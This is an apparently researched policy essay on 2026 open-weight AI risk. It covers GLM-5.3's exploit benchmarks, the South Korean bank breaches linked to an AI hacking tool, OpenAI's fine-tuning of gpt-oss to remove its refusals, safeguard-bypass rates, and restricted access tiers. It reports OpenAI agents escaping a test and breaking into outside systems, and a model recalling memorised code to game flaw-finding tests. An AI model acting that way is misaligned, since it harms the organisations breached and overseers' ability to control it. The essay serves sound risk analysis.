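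| Irregular | 13 simulated attacks with many stages | Completed 3 at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar test |

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages. The model being tested writes attack code and submits it to a tool that runs the code and checks what it achieved, so a plausible description of an attack earns no points. A model gets the full 16 points for a task if its code lets an attacker run any program they like.

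CAISI's score is higher than the Japanese one at least partly because CAISI counted the best of three attempts. This is a reasonable way to estimate the danger, since a real attacker can also try again. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports CAISI's estimate of the four-month lag and its judgement that no earlier open-weight model had been as capable at cyber tasks.

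The Japanese institute nearly told its government the opposite, that GLM-5.3 was less dangerous than GLM-5.2. In its first run GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, well below GLM-5.2. The staff checked the logs and found that the model had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings in the software that passes information to the model, and its average rose to 8.34. They could not tell which change had mattered most.

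In an earlier report, published on 2 October, the institute concluded from tests of GLM-5.2 that advanced attack skills had spread to open models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3 was already public by then, so the conclusion was out of date when the report came out.

With the corrected settings, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of control in eight tasks, and in seven of them it could run any code. Opus 4.8 reached that level in one task, but the institute did not retest it with the corrected settings, so the models' ranking is less certain than it looks. GLM-5.3's whole run cost about $679 at Z.ai's prices, or $97 for each of the seven complete attacks.

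Those attacks worked only on V8 by itself. In a real browser, an attacker would also have to escape the sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. The flaws were already public, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included descriptions or fixes of them. A good score on ExploitBench is therefore strong evidence that a model can attack outdated software, but weaker evidence that it can find new flaws.

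*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, researchers working with GLM-5.3 also found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another test, a smaller version of the model built an attack from two known flaws. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40. Specialists ran these tests, so the results are better evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with the model than of what a beginner could do.

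### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since its closed models compete with Z.ai's much cheaper ones. It also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the older of its restricted models, which makes the gap between the two companies look smaller than it did in Z.ai's own comparison with Mythos 5.

Still, the independent results mostly support what Anthropic said about the model's ability. Anthropic's testers recorded complete attacks in 12% of attempts, while the Japanese institute found code execution in 7 of 41 tasks, or 17%. Anthropic's figure is lower, though the two may not have counted success in the same way, and with only 41 tasks, a difference of two tasks could easily be chance. Mythos Preview came out about four months before GLM-5.3, and that gap also agrees with CAISI's estimate of the lag.

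Irregular's results are less alarming, because GLM-5.3 completed only three of the 13 scenarios. Each scenario requires the model to get into a network, move between machines and recover when something fails. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular had seen similar progress from closed models since GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.3 might therefore be as much as eight months behind on long attacks. UK AISI had similarly found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the best closed models on short tasks than on the simulated network. Open models seem to be catching up faster at writing an attack than at carrying out a whole break-in alone.

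Irregular also found that some tests of how well models find flaws may be unreliable. It hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had recalled the original code from training, which can reveal the flaw by showing what was changed. Irregular had seen closed models do this too. This might not matter to an attacker, since many companies run popular open-source code, but the skill may not carry over to private software the model has never seen.

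The results on safeguards are the most one-sided. In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past those of the Claude models in the comparison. Irregular recorded no refusals when it tested the version Z.ai released. Fasano and colleagues blame the lax safeguards for making malicious actors significantly more capable. But users who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI noted about GLM-5.2. Training GLM-5.3 to refuse more often would therefore probably have done little to limit what those actors gained.

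These tests didn't measure the marginal risk, which is how much more damage criminals would do with GLM-5.3 than without it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the flaws that models like Mythos were finding. GLM-5.3 may mostly make skilled criminals faster and may give unskilled ones new abilities, but the published tests don't show how many of either will use it.

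### What defenders got from open models

In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in because hosted closed models had refused to help. The attackers were OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also disclosed cases of its agents hacking into outside systems. In June, OpenAI agents got into an Australian government data portal with information on the public health insurance system, according to The Business Times' *South Korea investigates possible use of AI in hacks on its banks* (2026).

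A ban on open weights would have prevented none of these break-ins. At Hugging Face, it would have taken away the model the defenders used. The break-ins are good evidence that keeping a model's weights private isn't enough to make it safe, since a developer can lose control of what the model does without losing control of the weights.

The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence that defenders need the very best open models. Reading an attack log takes much less hacking ability than writing a new attack, and Hugging Face was able to do it with GLM-5.2. A rule that stopped only models as capable as GLM-5.3 would have left GLM-5.2 available. A closed provider could also have solved the problem by approving Hugging Face's security staff in advance for a model with fewer restrictions, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. But Hugging Face would have had to apply before the emergency and send stolen credentials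 to another company, which also owned the attackers.

Defenders can also use the strongest models to find flaws before criminals do. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 and security teams in China found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3*. When Z.ai announced the model, it had publicly disclosed 53 of the flaws and was still notifying the projects about thousands of others. Anthropic claims that its limited release of Mythos Preview to trusted defenders led to the discovery of more than 10,000 flaws. Neither figure comes from an independent count, but they suggest that a closed model can find a great many flaws if its developer lets enough defenders use it.

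Open weights give everyone else access. A small software project with no connection to Anthropic can download GLM-5.3 and check its own code, which may matter more to it than to a bank with a security department. But a criminal can check the same code. A two-week delay was also very short for volunteers who had just received a list of flaws to fix.

### The South Korean bank breaches

The House committees' report on Chinese AI claims that hackers who broke into South Korean banks in September and October 2026 used a tool built on a DeepSeek model.

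The breaches were real. Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks* gives figures for each firm, which total roughly 68,000: about 40,000 customers at Yegaram Savings Bank, 25,727 at Shinhan Bank, up to 2,200 corporate customer records at Welcome Savings Bank, and between 11 and 146 people at each of the other four. The thieves got names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits, and at some firms national identity numbers. Officials saw no sign that they had taken anything they could use directly to make payments, but fraudsters can use details of a loan application to sound convincing on the phone.

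The role of AI is less certain, and the evidence for each part of the story differs.

| Claim | Evidence in early October |
|---|---|
| Seven firms lost personal data | The firms reported it themselves |
| The same attacker hit all seven | Authorities found the same internet address at every firm |
| The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-language hacking tool | Investigators found traces of it on a server that they believe the attacker used |
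| ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | The American security company CrowdStrike concluded this |
| The attacker was a Chinese-speaking individual who wanted money | CrowdStrike thinks so, but nobody has verified the person's identity |

ARTEX is an open-source program that looks for weaknesses in a network, chooses a way in, and changes its approach based on what it finds. Companies can use such tools to test their own security. On 6 October, Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* reported that authorities had not confirmed that AI carried out the attacks, although one official called it "highly likely" that the attacker had used ARTEX.

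CrowdStrike's report came out the next day and named DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as the main model behind ARTEX, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). The attacker had also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, in Claude Code. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, but people can connect other companies' models to it, so its use is not evidence that the attacker used Claude. In one session the attacker asked for help with a résumé and entered a birth date that would make them 19, then gave their age as 26. These details might be false or belong to somebody else.

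The House report's claim is therefore plausible, but it states one company's attribution too firmly. The phrase "built on" is also misleading. The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) explains that ARTEX can connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as DeepSeek's. The attacker seems to have chosen DeepSeek.

### Could a closed model have done it?

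A closed model was very probably capable of the same work, because the attacks don't seem to have needed anything like the skills that ExploitBench tests. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) says the attackers avoided the banks' core networks and targeted systems for employees, contractors and loan agents. One likely method was to try passwords leaked from other websites, which criminals did long before language models existed. Regulators blamed weak authentication and said firms had kept too much data and let too many people see it.

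A closed developer could have refused the attacker's requests, closed the account after noticing hundreds of login attempts, or given the police the customer's records. But the attacker apparently also used Grok 4.6, a closed model, so its provider may have missed at least part of the activity. An attacker could also have divided the work into small requests that looked like ordinary security testing.

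Access to DeepSeek's weights may not have mattered. If the attacker rented V4.1-Flash from a hosting company, that company could have monitored the requests much as OpenAI or Anthropic could, and the case supports stricter rules for hosts. If the attacker ran the model on their own machines, nobody could have monitored the requests, and the case supports concern about open weights.

AI's main contribution was probably speed. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, told The Korea Times that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. Slow detection also helps an attacker that can work without rest, and Shinhan took more than 15 hours to notice its breach, Hana almost 42 and KB Kookmin nearly 68.

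The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks* reports that Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank detected and blocked attempts by the attacker. Woori was using an AI tool that attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, according to The Korea Times' *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026). Woori's success fits the view that ordinary defences still work against these attacks when companies maintain them, though it doesn't prove that the tool was responsible.

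The same article reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by about 20 trillion won, or 3%, in 11 days. Worried customers may have caused some of this, but deposits also move for other reasons, and the five include the two banks that blocked the attacks. Even if the breaches caused the entire drop, customers moved that money rather than losing it. The damage confirmed by mid-October was a serious theft of personal data, much less severe than the attacks on critical infrastructure that supporters of SB 1047 had in mind.

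### Whether time favours the defenders

Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private use of capable models could help criminals at many stages of their business, so that a few people could direct teams of hacking agents against many victims. The South Korean case looks like an early example. Saxe's argument does not depend on a model that can discover brilliant new attacks, and a safety test that measures only that ability could miss the models criminals find most useful. V4.1-Flash may be one of those models, since developers usually name their smaller and cheaper versions "Flash".

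Delaying open models can give defenders more time to patch flaws, and once an organisation has patched a flaw, no attacker can use it there, even with the best model. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a program in which a closed model finds a serious flaw in April. In a fairly optimistic case, 900 of them install the patch before an open model with the same ability appears in August, and the other 100 are exposed. If the open model appeared in December instead, and 90 of those 100 used the extra four months to install the patch, only 10 would be exposed. If none of them did, all 100 would be exposed in December.

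This is the best argument for holding back a model like GLM-5.3 for longer than two weeks. It supports a temporary delay better than a permanent ban, because the benefit shrinks as organisations fix the flaws that the model can find. Defenders without access to the restricted closed models would also have to wait, including some of the small organisations that are slowest to install fixes.

A ban on open models could also make it harder for South Korean banks to use AI against cyberattacks. Financial authorities there were considering easing the rules that separate banks' internal networks from the internet, partly to allow this use. In principle, a bank can run an open model inside a separated network under the existing rules, while a hosted model needs a connection to the outside.

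The evidence from 2026 makes it reasonable to fear open models that are good at hacking, and it supports testing them before release. It gives much less support to a general ban on open weights, or to an American ban on using GLM-5.3 now that criminals can get copies. Only Z.ai or the Chinese government could have extended the two-week delay.

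## gpt-oss and the evidence on biological weapons

Publishing a model that helps with biological weapons could do far more damage than publishing one that helps hackers, because a software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, while a vaccine takes much longer. The evidence is also harder to collect, since researchers can't run a trial in which people try to cause an epidemic. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It delayed the release in July for more safety tests, according to Transformer, and published the weights in August.

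### OpenAI attacks its own model

Developers of open models had mostly tested whether the released model refused dangerous requests, but anyone can change a model after its release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, studied how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss in biology and hacking in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed the attacker could retrain a finished model and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

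They then did what an attacker might do. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable, and trained it further on biology with access to web search. They compared it with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1 in its May 2025 version, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a closed OpenAI model.

OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" risk in biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the others. In further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1. It was very good at written questions but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Training it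 to hack barely improved its hacking ability.

On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as unaltered gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add only a small risk, and Wallace and colleagues say this contributed to the decision to release it.

OpenAI defined the risk levels, tested its own model and decided what to do with the results. SecureBio's involvement makes the scores more credible, but it did not make the decision independent. Matching o3 is reassuring only if o3 was well below the High threshold, and OpenAI was already treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. On the other hand, the researchers did not retrain the Chinese models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were and therefore overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added.

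Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that someone with better data or tools might have got more capability out of gpt-oss. This problem grows with time, because an attacker in late 2026 could train the same weights on the answers of much stronger models. But most attackers would have no reason to do this, since they could start from a newer open model. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says the open-weight models her team tested were "quite comparable" to frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap.

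The models in OpenAI's comparison are now old, and its results provide almost no evidence about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Each new model has to be tested separately, and few are tested as thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all the paper's recommendations for evaluating open models, and most met none.

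### A trial with 153 novices

A model can do well on biology questions and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the participants had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with no instructions, to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use only the internet. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

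| | Models and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completion of the core sequence that the researchers had assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main measure, but nine successes are too few to show much. Two more in that group would have put it ahead. Its success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or making success more than two and a half times as likely. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

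The researchers later pooled all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate, though they had not planned this analysis in advance. It suggested that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with no benefit.

The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into virologists in eight weeks. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which are some of the hardest parts of an attack and were not part of the trial. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks or know more biology than the participants. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and comes first. An attacker might also choose an easier project. *The Myth of the “Tacit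 Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to harm needs only basic laboratory skills.

Tests done on a computer give much more alarming results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't making full use of them.

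The gap may exist because hands-on skill is the real obstacle, or because the models in the laboratory trial gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task required participants to choose pieces of DNA and a method of joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the group with models as requesting the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56.

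The 41% may overstate the novices' skill, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. It still suggests that hands-on skill was a smaller barrier than it first appeared. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. This is a reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, but it can't replace one, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early November.

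The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February. Open models trail closed ones by about six months, so an open model could match the ones tested in a trial by the time the results appear. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by someone who worked on the trial, recommends running such a trial every six months. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them urgently.

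### Taking dangerous knowledge out of a model

Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals because the weights still contain the knowledge the model was refusing to share. Researchers have tried to delete that knowledge from finished models, a method called unlearning. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning.

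A developer can instead remove dangerous documents from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats, over ten times as much as with earlier methods, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it. Filtering therefore hinders an attacker who already has the right documents less than one who doesn't know what to look for.

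A partial filter may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that halving. The remaining biology data presumably covered most of what was in the full datasets.

Outsiders find it hard to tell how well companies filter their training data. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) that the large companies could afford this filtering but were "incredibly secretive" about their training.

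A thorough filter removes knowledge that helps people make vaccines as well as viruses. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument". A developer that wants one version with advanced virology and one without it has to train two models, which is prohibitively expensive for frontier models.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both versions from one training run. The researchers, from AE Studio, Anthropic and other organizations, add a small group of neurons to each layer of the model for each sensitive subject. For example, when the training text is about virology, the virology neurons are active and learn from it. The developer can later delete them. With four removable subjects, one run produces 16 versions of the model, from one with all four to one with none.

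The researchers tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. According to the summary *Anthropic Develops GRAM* (2026), deleting a module worked as well as filtering the training data and did not make the model worse at other things. Roland and colleagues report that deletion removed abilities better than filtering when only a few training documents had labels, which matters because nobody can label every dangerous page on the internet.

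According to AE Studio, this is the research Amodei cited in July 2026 as a way to make open weights safer. It is still far from use. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied it to its own products. The researchers also found that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects they had supposedly lost, so a very large model might be dangerous even without its virology module.

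Another proposal, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), applies the idea to models that are already divided into many parts called experts. Training directs hazardous knowledge into a few experts, which the developer removes from the public version but keeps in the version for authorised users.

These methods make relearning harder but not impossible, and it may get easier. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that AI agents increasingly do the engineering an attacker would need to get around a safeguard. An extra month of skilled work is a serious obstacle to an amateur in 2026, but much less of one if an open model can do the work.

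If these methods succeed, they would concentrate control far less than a ban would. The public would get nearly all of a strong model's capabilities, and the developer would keep the full version. A software company would hardly notice the difference, but a small vaccine company would have to ask the developer for access.

### Release in tiers

Someone would then have to decide who gets the full version. Özcan and colleagues propose standards that tie a model's openness to its demonstrated safety. Most models would stay freely available. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but was still valuable to science, its developer could give copies only to verified researchers, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with their data. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, without receiving its weights.

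Vetting is weak protection if copies can spread, as LLaMA's did. A sandbox avoids this problem, but researchers who use one depend on the developer much as customers of a closed model do. Özcan and colleagues admit that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

Attackers may also be able to rebuild what a developer withholds. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), Britain's AISI describes a test of whether agents can recreate specialised biology tools from limited public information. It warns that if they can, this may undermine restrictions on access to the originals.

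### Before or after a first attack

Amodei's case for acting early depends on claims about people as well as models. In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he writes that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He fears there are many such people, and that if killing millions became easy, one of them would eventually do it. He also thinks an attack could be quick while a defence would take years. This argument justifies restricting models only if the restrictions would keep these people from getting the help they need to carry out an attack.

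Each of these claims could turn out to be false. Good trials might show that much stronger models still give little help outside a computer. Early detection and faster vaccines could shorten the years needed to mount a defence. If an equally capable model is already available from a foreign developer, restrictions on American ones will stop very few attackers. There may also be few people willing to carry out an attack. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with humanity's long-term survival, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism." The article adds that those who do rarely have the expertise and resources. However, a model might supply the expertise.

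Scott Alexander expects a campaign for an early ban to fail and would rather wait. His case for waiting, in Astral Codex Ten, depends on three premises:

1. AI will make attackers slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective.
2. Somebody will carry out a small attack in the meantime, and people will learn that AI helped.
3. Governments will then act quickly and firmly enough to prevent a large one.

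He supports the first two by pointing to the poor record of bioterrorists. The median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed nobody, and most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not spread widely. If AI doubled an attacker's effectiveness, somebody who would have killed one person with anthrax letters might kill two. He expects the government to panic at that point.

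He concedes that the warning might not come in time. Whether it does depends on how often people attempt attacks and how quickly AI improves. For example, suppose that attempts are independent of each other and that people always discover when AI helped.

| Attempts with AI's help per year | Time between slight and vast help | Chance of at least one warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 every two years | 4 years | 86% |
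| 1 every two years | 1 year | 39% |
| 2 | 1 year | 86% |
| 2 | 3 months | 39% |

Alexander replies that AI would also make attempts more frequent, which is the change from the second row to the third. The fourth row shows that faster progress could cancel this out. He also argues that hacking alone would frighten governments into acting. The South Korean bank breaches are an early test of this, though a weak one because the damage was limited. The authorities responded in part by considering how to let banks use more AI.

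His third premise is the most doubtful for open weights. After a small attack with an open model, a government can only stop later releases, and only by developers it can reach. The small attack would come too late as a warning if someone could make the same weights much more dangerous with better training or tools. To be useful, the warning has to come before the release of the model that makes a large attack possible, and that release may come long before the large attack.

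A third position accepts the danger but does not favour campaigning against release. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on the same forum, guesses that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons might cause 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. It argues that such models would reduce larger later risks, especially the risk of humans losing control of AI, by enough to outweigh those deaths. It does not advocate releasing them, because the benefit is so uncertain. If open weights do not reduce the later risks, the argument gives no reason to accept the deaths.

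Governments have options between banning models now and doing nothing until an attack. RAND recommends adding obstacles at every stage, including checks on who orders synthetic DNA, early detection of misuse, and the ability to trace an attack to its source. Guerra notes that safeguards in models might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a state with a sophisticated weapons programme.

Some governments have begun to do this before any attack, contrary to what Alexander's view of politics would suggest. In autumn 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave them tempered praise, according to a Science article listed by Homeland Security Newswire. Checks on DNA orders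 can stop an attacker whichever model gave the advice, even an open model that nobody can withdraw.

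## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, which few may fully use

In 2026, only a small group of selected users could fully use the strongest American models, even without a ban on open weights. Anthropic and OpenAI chose most of these users, though the US government did so for a few weeks in June.

### The partners in Project Glasswing

Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic was testing a model called Mythos. A draft blog post that the company had accidentally made public described it as far better at hacking than any other model. Shares in seven computer-security companies fell by 5% to 11%.

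On 7 April Anthropic announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and a flaw in video software in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic wanted the makers of the most important software to fix such flaws before attackers got a similar model.

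The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic chose partners whose software many others depend on. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, so 50 well-chosen partners can protect far more people than 50 random ones. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Techzine, citing the Financial Times,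 says NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

Everyone else had to rely on weaker public models or wait for the partners' patches. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had been offered them by then. The choice of partners also affected competition, because any security company without Mythos had to compete with companies that had it. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the seven companies whose shares had fallen in March, were launch partners. The other five may have been among the partners Anthropic did not name at the launch.

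### What the head start achieved

Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the update describes those results in more detail.

| Serious flaws in open-source software by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
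| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some that only the model had rated | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About 38% of the flaws that people checked were not real or were less serious than the model had estimated. The partners' total may include similar errors, though Cloudflare, which found 400 serious flaws, thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

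The low number of patches matters more. The project was only six weeks old, and Anthropic may have missed some patches that maintainers did not announce. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. For volunteers, more time before attackers caught up would have helped more than a faster search. Companies with their own security staff could fix flaws more quickly. In three weeks, businesses had used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. Companies like these probably lost the most by being outside Glasswing, because they could have acted on what Mythos found.

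Anthropic had expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with hacking ability similar to Mythos's. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), although OpenAI also restricted the model's riskiest functions. Attackers had to wait until the end of August, almost five months after Glasswing began, for a similar model they could freely download. That model, GLM-5.3, was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing attacks.

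The partners that joined in June had less than three months before GLM-5.3 became available. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes sooner. For a flaw found on 2 June, the 90 days ended on 31 August, just as the model came out. Any organisation that had not installed the patch by then faced attackers who had both a description of the flaw and a model that could help exploit it.

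### Nineteen days in June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The letter barred foreign nationals from the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, Fortune reported. Fable 5 was the version for the general public, with safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 was for vetted organisations. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so Glasswing partners could presumably return to that older model.

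The government feared that someone could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that officials had given no details in the letter and had described only one narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration in which the trick revealed a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models could find them too.

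Access returned in stages.

| Users | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 US companies and agencies approved by the government | 1 July | Cleared on 26 June |
| Other Glasswing partners, American and foreign | 1 July | Still waiting on 1 July |
| The general public | 1 July | Never had access |

The public went without Fable 5 for 19 days. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic was still negotiating access for the wider group of partners after that.

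According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the company offered to let federal authorities test new frontier models before release and to assign research teams to make sure its models did not conflict with government priorities. The government also influenced OpenAI without a public order. According to DW, officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

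### GPT-6 Astra and the levels of access

On 1 September OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking functions at first. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name them.

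The public version of GPT-6 Astra could review code for security problems but would not write attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

Security professionals can apply to OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which has two levels. Daybreak Blue offers general models adapted for defence, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically to find flaws and test attacks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. In November OpenAI gave selected Red customers a new model, GPT-6 Cyber. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that it completed 95% of the tasks on one test of writing attacks against remote systems, while Astra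 at the Blue level refused them all. The gap was much smaller on a test of finding weaknesses in websites, where GPT-6 Cyber scored 40.3% and Astra 32%, so much of the difference between the two levels is in what the models are permitted to do.

This can hurt defenders, who often write an attack to prove that a flaw is real. Some security researchers complained that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. If these researchers use the same open models, OpenAI's restriction has pushed them to a weaker tool without hindering the attackers.

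Anthropic also loosened its restrictions. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code without talking to the model directly. They got a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they couldn't ask for an attack. In October Anthropic opened a verification programme with three levels of access, and any security team could apply. By mid-November the newest version, Mythos 5.2, cost $8 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview after the free credits ran out.

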